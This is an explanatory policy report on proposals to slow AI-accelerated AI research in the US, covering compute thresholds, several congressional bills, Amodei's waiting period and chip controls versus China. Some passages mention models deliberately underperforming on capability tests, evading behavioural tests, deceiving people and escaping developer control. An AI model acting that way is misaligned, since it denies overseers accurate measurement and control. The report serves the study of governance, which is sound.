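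Legislators keep using compute because the alternatives are harder to apply. The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law covers it, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can check. Compute meets all three criteria well. Nobody can measure a model's research ability before training it, and a company might train a model to do badly on a test of that ability. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which companies should report, but a poor way to decide when one of their models has begun to change the pace of research.

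Kwon and Casper suggest two other triggers. The first is whether a company relies on the model for important work. This would cover automated research directly, but it would depend on the company's own description. The second is the total compute spent on running a model in-house. Auditors could check this total more easily, but the trigger would also cover a company that used AI heavily for routine office work.

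California's first review is due by 1 January 2027. It can recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which would take effect only if the legislature adopted them. A lower revenue threshold could extend the law to research-only companies that belong to a group with some sales, but changing the definitions would not require companies to report when a model starts doing AI research.

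## How would rules tied to the pace of AI research work?

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, and no state requires a company to report that its models have begun to speed up its research. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward several bills, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft. Most of these proposals would apply when a company trains or releases a large model. Only three would directly slow or stop the work that leads to the next model: a clause in the SAFE AI Act, a waiting period that Dario Amodei proposed on 30 November, and a bill to ban superintelligence.

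| Proposal | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A training run above 10^26 operations, plus large revenue and spending | A published safety framework and yearly audits; the government can suspend work that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A very large training run, plus large revenue or spending | Tests, public reports and outside evaluators; a judge can halt a model |
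| MONITOR Act | The planned release of an advanced model | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Use of a model inside or outside the company | Government tests, and powers to block a release and limit growth in capabilities |
| Amodei's waiting period | A powerful new model | 60 to 90 days in which the model can't help build its successor |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A training run of at least 10^25 operations | A pause until a new department is ready, and a permanent ban on superintelligence |

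### Reporting to the government

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. It would put much of the state laws into federal law. As introduced, the bill uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, but it covers companies that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The states' revenue threshold is $500 million in a single year, so the federal bill would reach start-ups that spend heavily on research and sell little.

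The bill would require a company's safety framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model in-house, as well as whether to release it. It also counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. That definition would probably have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which fell outside California's law.

The July text is weaker on automated research. It defines a catastrophic risk much as the states do, by deaths or damage in a single incident, so a company could again leave a research speed-up out of its reports. The official in charge could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so as algorithms improve, the threshold will miss increasingly capable models.

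Zvi Mowshowitz also worried that enforcement of the July bill would depend on a single under secretary in the Commerce Department. If that person took no interest, nobody else could act, because the bill also took powers away from the states. He added in *AI #179 Part 2* that much of the text was not very binding. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version leaves stronger state laws in place, so a state could still act if the federal government did not. The bill still sets no binding federal safety standards.

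In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that had asked the White House to publish its testing framework, proposed a more direct rule that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would give officials information that a summary of catastrophic risks can omit.

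Companies could still write such reports to reveal as little as possible. Mowshowitz, reviewing Amodei's November essay, can't think of a way to specify a risk report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law while keeping a separate policy. This problem is worse for written judgements than for figures. A company can describe its research as "supervised by humans" under almost any arrangement. It has less freedom in reporting how much compute its AI agents used last month, because an auditor can check the figure against the company's computing records.

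### Asking for approval

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. They say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Independent organisations would test the models.

Senators have proposed similar ideas. In 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed making developers submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Energy Department before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that companies would have had to hand over code, training data and weights on request. In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed independent pre-release audits based on NIST standards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework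 for Frontier AI*.

Requiring approval at release would do little about automated research, because a developer refused permission to sell Heron could still use it to build a successor. The lost revenue might leave the developer with fewer chips later, but a refusal could also give it a reason to stop selling its best models and use them only for research.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October, would give the government much less power. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so doubling the speed of a company's research would not be grounds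 for a court order on its own. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model's development or use.

According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy framework behind the draft applies to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. One advantage is that a developer with no sales would still have duties if it spent enough on research. Another is that outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

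Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused Anthropic of offering some transparency in return for overriding important state laws. He quoted Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER on rule-making and emergency shutdowns. Bullock said one possible reason was that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse those two powers. After the events of June, Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved. But a court hearing takes time, and requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe would prevent officials from acting on early signs.

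Anthropic told The Next Web that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Amodei wrote in his November essay that any federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas.

### Limiting how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the signers of the July letter asked for. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Maloy argues that companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

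The pacing clause would let CAISI, the government's testing body, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a set level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Under a limit on growth, CAISI might allow a company to gain 12 points a year on some index of AI capabilities. If the company's next model scored 8 points higher than its last, it would have to wait eight months before building anything stronger. A 2-point gain would require a two-month wait. A limit on inputs might instead cap the compute that a company uses to run experiments or AI researchers, though better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap each year.

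The clause allows CAISI to write limits but does not require it to. Trump dismissed the September calls for a slowdown, and an administration that shared his view could decide not to write any. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. If the whole field moved at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before.

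### How a waiting period would work

Amodei's proposal is simpler to apply. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators based inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider rules on the pace of the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a stronger one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and that a qualified agency could extend it.

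A simple example shows what the wait changes. Suppose a company needs 120 days to develop one model, and each new model makes research 25% faster. The second model then takes 96 days, the third takes 76.8, and so on, with each taking 20% less time than the one before. The total for n generations is:

600 × (1 − 0.8^n) days

This never reaches 600, however large n is. The eighth generation is ready on day 499, and later models come so quickly that any number of them would fit before day 600. A real company would run short of chips or ideas first, but the example shows what people fear about the loop.

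Now suppose the company must wait w days after each model, and that all work on the next one stops during the wait. The total becomes:

600 × (1 − 0.8^n) + n × w days

With a 14-day wait, the company completes seven generations in 600 days, counting each one when its wait ends. With a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, it completes three. In both cases, it has also trained one more model that is still waiting on day 600. The wait matters more as research speeds up. Seventy-five days is less than the time needed for the first model but three times as long as the eighth would take. With a 75-day wait, the company could never complete more than about five generations a year, however good its models became.

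But Amodei's rule would not stop all work. It would keep the newest model out of research on its successor, while the staff and the older models carried on. In the example, the previous model works at 80% of the new one's speed, so a 75-day wait costs the company only 15 days of progress, and a 14-day wait costs about three. Later on, the company can finish a model before the previous one's wait is over, and it has to work with models two generations behind its newest. These are the days on which the eighth model would finish training:

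| Wait after each model | If all work stops | If older models keep working |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 499 | Day 499 |
| 14 days | Day 597 | Day 519 |
| 75 days | Day 1,024 | Day 594 |

A realistic 75-day wait therefore delays the eighth model by about three months, compared with nearly a year and a half for a complete stop. The wait still prevents the runaway at day 600, because a model finished during any 75-day stretch can't do research within that stretch. But the number of new models in each stretch can keep rising, so the wait slows the acceleration but doesn't limit how fast new models can eventually appear.

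The time a company loses also depends on how much better each new model is. As long as development takes longer than the wait, the loss is the length of the wait multiplied by the share of speed the company gives up by using the older model. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a 75-day wait would set the company back 37.5 days instead of 15. The rule therefore slows a company most after a large improvement, when people have the most to learn about the new model.

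Amodei's range of 60 to 90 days is also about long enough to learn something from a study. METR's study of Anthropic took 77 days, far longer than a 14-day wait would allow.

A company could reduce the effect of a required wait in two ways. If every model brings the same wait, however much it improves on the last one, the company has a reason to make fewer, larger jumps in capability, which are harder to study. A limit on capability growth avoids this problem, because a larger jump uses up more of the allowance. The company could also use early versions of a model during training, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, so a wait that starts when training ends would start too late. Starting it when staff first use any version for research would help.

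### Would the rule protect the big companies?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules that suit them, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Freedom Bunker reports a similar complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else.

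A waiting period would be a strange form of regulatory capture. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a similar law would delay the leaders while a start-up with a weaker model caught up. Trump's objection in September was almost the opposite of a complaint about capture. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him as asking when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The accusation of capture fits Anthropic's October draft better, because that draft would have overridden state laws and stopped most federal agencies from suspending a model.

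Le Pogam also objects that Amodei says a lot about making AI trustworthy but nothing about how to do the same for the regulator. An agency that could extend the waiting period repeatedly would have close to a veto. A law could set out the grounds for an extension, limit its length and let a court review it, which would avoid the open-ended discretion that Commerce Secretary Lutnick kept over Anthropic's models in June.

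### Anthropic's 14-day trial and six-week delay

Anthropic has begun a shorter version of the waiting period on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the wait could grow over time. In the example, a 14-day wait delays each generation by about three days, so the trial is more useful for testing whether such a rule can work than for slowing progress.

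The trial exempts work on alignment (making models do what people intend), security and safety. The newest model may be the best tool for finding its own faults, so keeping it out of safety research would slow the work that the wait is supposed to help. But safety research and capability research overlap a great deal. A training method that makes a model follow complicated instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt. If Congress wrote the exemption into law, somebody outside the company would have to make some of those decisions.

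Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Amodei announced that pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, so that the company could improve its security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by January. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

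Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. But Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

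Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect on the world, with dangerous capabilities postponed by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks.

The two claims are compatible, because a six-week delay can erase a good part of one company's lead while hardly affecting when somebody first builds a dangerous model. Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the delay, but its rivals are not waiting, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A waiting period for every frontier company would avoid this problem within the United States, but not in China.

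### A pause and a ban

Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw AI that is too powerful for people to control. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September.

According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause all work on models trained with at least 10^25 operations until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such models, or deploy any they had not yet released. The bill would also permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could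 destroy or disempower humanity, and restrict systems that could help create it. People who recklessly broke some of these rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

If Casar is right that the next few generations of AI could escape human control, a wait of 60 to 90 days is too little, because it would give people more time to find problems without requiring anyone to solve them before carrying on. Amodei's fifth principle, that companies must meet safety thresholds before advancing their models, would partly address this gap. Whether it would be enough depends on how demanding the thresholds were and who decided that a company had met them.

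The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill has a different weakness. It would end when the department was ready, whether or not anyone had learned to control more powerful models. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules. The threshold is also so broad that the pause would stop companies from fine-tuning many models that are now well behind the frontier.

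Amodei considers any pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wishes Amodei would say whether he would want a pause that included every country. The argument about rivals would not apply to such a pause, but Amodei's other reasons would, namely that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

### What should trigger a limit?

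A rule tied to the pace of AI research needs a measure that officials can use to decide when to act. Training compute is easy to count but is a weak indicator of whether a model can do research, so several people have suggested alternatives.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested measure, which came from Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. More generally:

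perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. (Models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.) Perplexity takes little computation, and models won't reach a perfect score on it as they do on many tests, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, such as a program that works. It can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text, so a company at its perplexity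 limit could keep improving its models that way. This is a serious flaw in a measure meant to limit automated research, which depends heavily on the skills that reinforcement learning improves.

Tests of research ability come closer to measuring what officials want to know. Officials could give a model an open problem in AI research, as Anthropic did in its safety experiment, or use a public contest like the NanoGPT speedrun. But models become too capable for tests to measure, as happened with METR's time-horizon test in 2026. If a high score triggered a 75-day wait, a company would have a reason to want a low one. It could train the model to do badly or test it without its best tools. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

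Another option is to measure how much faster research is going, as Anthropic's warning threshold of two years of progress in one year does. This is the most direct measure of the danger, but also the hardest to apply. Given how uncertain METR was about Anthropic's figure, a regulator who had to prove that research had more than doubled in speed could spend months arguing with the company while research continued.

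In his September essay, Amodei preferred checkpoints based on what a model can do. NDTV Profit explains that once a model reached a set level of capability, the company would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. Amodei thought companies could get around limits on training compute, or on the use of AI to improve AI, more easily than tests of behaviour. His own waiting period limits the use of AI to improve AI, so the same concern applies to it. He also warned that powerful models may evade tests of behaviour.

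IFP favours preparing for a slowdown before deciding whether to have one. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* recommends steps that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. Congress could apply this idea by writing if-then rules, in which a duty already defined in law takes effect when a measurement crosses a set level. Companies would know in advance what to expect, and officials would not have to invent a response during an emergency, as they did in June.

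The right threshold depends on what happens when a company crosses it. A false alarm that leads to an extra report takes some staff time, but one that leads to a 75-day wait could set a company back by weeks. A rough measure with a low threshold, such as the compute spent on AI researchers, is therefore good enough to require disclosure or bring in evaluators. A waiting period or a cap on capabilities needs better evidence, probably from several measures together and from people who can see inside the company. Evaluators with that access could also notice when a company was performing badly on purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators employee-level access, but Mowshowitz reports that neither has fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

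### The votes in Congress

None of these bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues.

An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even with every Democrat in favour it would need four Republicans. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get them. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that winning that many Republicans would be hard without weakening the rules until they are of little use.

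He sees better prospects for measures that already have support in both parties, such as stronger security for model weights, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports. He also mentions "kill switches". Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in July that would require companies to keep a working way to shut their models down. Congress could attach such measures to bills it has to pass anyway. The measures would make it easier to stop a dangerous model but would not limit how fast a company could develop the next one.

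## Would tighter chip controls make a slowdown safer or the race faster?

The three chip bills in the defence package are much closer to becoming law than any bill that would slow American AI companies. Congress could therefore lengthen the American lead over China before deciding how to use the extra time. Dario Amodei and IFP want companies to use that time to make automated research safe. Critics expect tighter controls to make an agreement with China harder and the race more intense.

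### Why a lead might buy time

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian states allows. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian) quotes his warning that if American companies slow by more than that, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Amodei therefore wanted the lead to be "as large as possible". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on renting chips abroad. In November, he again called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

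IFP similarly argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to build defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and more leverage in negotiations. The lead would also make caution easier to justify, and American companies "could then shift" compute from automated research to safety, security and commercial products.

The argument that tighter chip controls would make a slowdown safer works only if three things are true: falling behind is so dangerous that a country shouldn't slow down without a lead, tighter controls lengthen that lead by a useful amount, and companies use the extra time for safety rather than to get further ahead.

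Amodei argued for stricter chip controls in early 2025, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, but says he became convinced of the need to pace AI development only in mid-2026. His case for controls therefore doesn't depend on a slowdown, and he would presumably still support them without one.

### How much of the lead would a waiting period use?

Take the earlier example, in which the first model needs 120 days of work and each new model makes research 25% faster. Suppose a Chinese developer follows exactly the same path eight months (243 days) behind, with no waiting periods and no help from American models. This is the American lead when the eighth model is finished:

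| 75-day wait | If all work stops during the wait | If older models keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Applied once | 168 days | 228 days |
| Applied after every model | None: China is 282 days ahead | 148 days |

If all work stopped after every model, three waits would take 225 days off the American company's lead, and the Chinese developer would finish the fifth model first. Under Amodei's proposal, work would continue with older models, so the American company would still have about 60% of its lead at the eighth model.

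Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports results from the AI Futures Project's much more detailed model. If a wait of 60 to 90 days applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Delays of that length would use up a quarter of an eight-month lead by the first milestone and roughly half by the second, so the United States could probably adopt the waiting period and stay ahead without tighter chip controls.

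Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* made a similar argument about safety rules in general. It estimated that America's tenfold compute advantage was worth one to two years, and that the burden of safety rules was so small by comparison that it was unclear whether they would hurt at all.

Amodei thinks a longer slowdown, with an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But the United States currently leads by less than a year. To take that much time without falling behind, it would need either a lead close to IFP's best case of over two years or an agreement with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which no plausible set of chip controls could provide.

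### If China follows, does it slow down too?

The example assumed that China would keep going at the same speed whatever American companies did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is wrong because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. It compares them to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind the leader. Chinese developers can distil American models, copy efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, and buy training data more cheaply a few months after its release.

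ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation. The estimate builds on IFP's work. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as leading Chinese ones, which by itself should produce a lead of about 13 months, but distillation closes roughly half of that gap. ChinaTalk also suspects that the true lead is about two months longer than public models show, because American companies wait longer to release their best models.

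A slowdown in America would therefore slow China to some extent. If American companies held new models back for six more months, Chinese developers would wait six more months to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the gap more, because they would slow American companies' own progress. According to ChinaTalk, such limits would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. *America First*, in the mtslive newsletter, raises the question of whether slowing American models might slow the whole field without a treaty.

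This is a problem for a plan that combines pacing with a crackdown on distillation. Suppose that American companies fall six months behind their normal schedule. If China could learn nothing from them, a lead of 13 months would shrink to seven. If China depended on them completely, it would slow by six months too, and a lead of six or seven months would stay the same. The United States ends up about equally far ahead either way, but Chinese models improve more slowly in the second case. China actually depends on American models only partly, so stopping distillation may still be worthwhile. But a slowdown would erase part of the lead gained, because delays to American models would no longer delay Chinese ones.

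Theft could also erase much of the lead. IFP says AI companies can't currently stop well-resourced state-backed thieves from taking model weights, and that foreign governments would probably prioritize stealing a model capable of fully automated research. Chip controls would still limit how many copies the thief could run, but the developer would lose the advantage it gained from months of work on the model. A government that planned to use its lead for safety would need to protect the weights first.

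### What would make companies spend the time on safety?

Amodei explains why time is more useful now than it was in 2023, when others first called for a pause. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do some of the things that worry researchers, so researchers can study that behavior.

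But chip controls don't require anyone to do this research. IFP says only that companies could move compute to safety research. The three chip bills would restrict exporters and foreign suppliers, and none would make an American AI company slow down, run more tests or hire safety researchers.

Export controls ease only the competitive pressure between countries. Competition among US companies is just as important, and *Pacing the Frontier* raises it as a concern too. If Chinese developers fell two years behind, Anthropic and OpenAI would still be within a few months of each other, and Anthropic's investors would still expect it to win customers.

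Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Amodei asked everyone to slow down while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei partly agrees, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

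IFP suggests that the government could fund some safety and security work through contracts between CAISI and AI companies, for example by subsidising compute for the companies' alignment teams. IFP wants CAISI to have a total budget of at least $84 million a year. Anthropic alone spends over 100 times as much on computing in a single quarter, so a subsidy from that budget would change little. IFP also wants CAISI to draft guidelines on how companies should divide their resources between capabilities and safety, but does not ask companies to commit to following them.

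A mandatory waiting period would do more, but it would not ensure that the company used its newest model for safety research in the meantime. Embedded evaluators could at least report how the company used the time.

Without a rule of this kind, tighter chip controls make a slowdown *possible* for longer but do nothing to bring one about.

### Would a bigger lead make the leader go faster?

Controls could speed up American research by leaving more chips for American companies, but the effect is probably small. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for China. If each was about as powerful as an H100, their combined computing power would be about 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, and about equal to what it expects Huawei to produce. Sending those chips to American companies would therefore slow China much more than it would speed up the United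 States.

The political effect is harder to estimate. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research group GovAI, met several people in Washington who wanted tighter controls so that the United States would be more comfortable slowing down. Qian asked them how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. But some ways to get one, such as using AI to improve AI, are things a slowdown is supposed to limit.

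Qian thinks the answer is missing partly for psychological reasons. People who worry about China move from one measure to another, so even a clear lead in model capabilities doesn't reassure them. They may cite China's electricity generation, which is about twice that of the United States, although industry uses almost two thirds of it and extra electricity can't make up for missing chips. Others worry that talented researchers are going home to China, but of 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If each new fear justifies waiting for a larger lead, the need to get ahead first can be used to argue against regulation indefinitely.

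80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". IFP estimates a similar lead but treats it as time that could be spent on safety, whereas Sacks sees it as a reason not to lose any time. A lead of 18 months might not change his mind, since he could still say that every month counts.

Congress could reduce this problem by deciding in advance how large a lead is enough. It might require a waiting period for as long as CAISI judged that American models were at least six months ahead. People would still argue about the measurement, but changing the target would require changing the law. Supporters of controls who really want a slowdown should find such a rule attractive.

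### How Beijing and Washington reacted

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026, less than two weeks before President Trump and President Xi Jinping were due to meet. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest (The Korea Times, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026).

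The harshest phrase came from an editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to the Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributes the phrase to Xi himself, which would make it a much more serious rejection. An editorial in a state newspaper is a useful sign of official opinion, but it isn't a decision by China's leader.

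The criticism was also mostly about containment. The editorial objected to the provisions against China, and Guo said that all parties should work together on AI. Neither statement shows that Beijing would accept limits on its own developers if Washington dropped the controls. But they do show how Beijing reacts to a proposal that combines Chinese cooperation on safety with American efforts to keep China behind.

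Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but thinks presenting them in an aggressively adversarial way doesn't lead to good outcomes. A government could instead describe the controls in narrower terms and avoid talk of dominance. This would probably help a little, though Chinese officials care about the chips as well as the language. Paul Triolo, an analyst who discussed the controls in the newsletter aiproem, worries about a race that raises the risks for everyone and thinks direct dialogue may matter more than further restrictions.

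Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development as slowly as possible and try to slow China down only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. His plan avoids a hostile move just before asking for cooperation. But the United States would give up some of its lead before knowing whether China would respond, which is the risk Amodei wants chip controls to reduce.

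IFP's claim that a longer lead gives negotiators leverage is also uncertain. A country that can't win a race has a good reason to agree to end it, but also a good reason to refuse if the agreement would lock it into second place. The United States could make an agreement more attractive by offering to relax the controls in return for limits on Chinese research, but Amodei wants to keep them in place while the two countries coordinate. That would protect the American lead if the talks failed, but China would gain less from an agreement.

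The United States and China stayed in contact despite the dispute. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps, announced around Xi's visit, to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline is much easier to agree on than a limit on research, so it is weak evidence about whether chip controls would prevent a larger deal.

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". That view is hard to reconcile with his willingness to sell China the H200, because if the winner takes everything, even a modest amount of extra compute for China is a large risk. Alberto notes that Sam Altman, who had backed Amodei's proposal, replied indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

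Trump had other reasons to hold back on controls. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that China could respond by restricting rare earths, which American companies need for missiles, drones and other high-tech products. A 2025 truce had kept the supply flowing in return for lower tariffs. Kyle Chan of Brookings added that America's AI boom relies on many data-centre components from China, so retaliation could slow American AI as well. Despite its caution in September, the administration restricted rented chips in November.

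### Would a Chinese lead be so dangerous?

The argument for slowing down only while ahead depends on what would happen if China took the lead. Amodei warns that Chinese projects might take alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid, or that they might succeed and use AI, for example in drones, to dominate democracies militarily.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the rest of the argument "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. The United States could have the best model for mathematics while China had AI in more factories and vehicles. Winning a war with AI-driven drones also takes minerals, factories, trained engineers and supply chains, which a better benchmark score doesn't provide.

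He also points out that Amodei fears powerful AI will escape human control, but assumes when writing about China that the same AI will obey the Chinese government. This contradiction is less serious than it looks, because Amodei presents these as two separate dangers. It still matters for policy, because if loss of control is the more likely danger, an American company that races ahead could cause the same disaster as a Chinese one.

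Bauschard accepts that a specific gap could be decisive, such as China being able to attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems couldn't detect or repair. IFP estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months. At that rate, an eight-month lead is roughly a threefold difference in capability. Whether that would be enough to win a conflict depends on how well the other side has protected its systems, and neither Amodei nor IFP provides an estimate.

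Analysts disagree about whether a lead would last. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an argument that Chinese companies could reach superintelligence soon after American ones, just as the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* argues that even a very short lead in capability could have long-term consequences. This is more plausible for automated AI research than for earlier technologies, since the first country to use AI to speed up AI research could pull away. But that is also a reason to fear any developer, American or not, that automates AI research without adequate controls.

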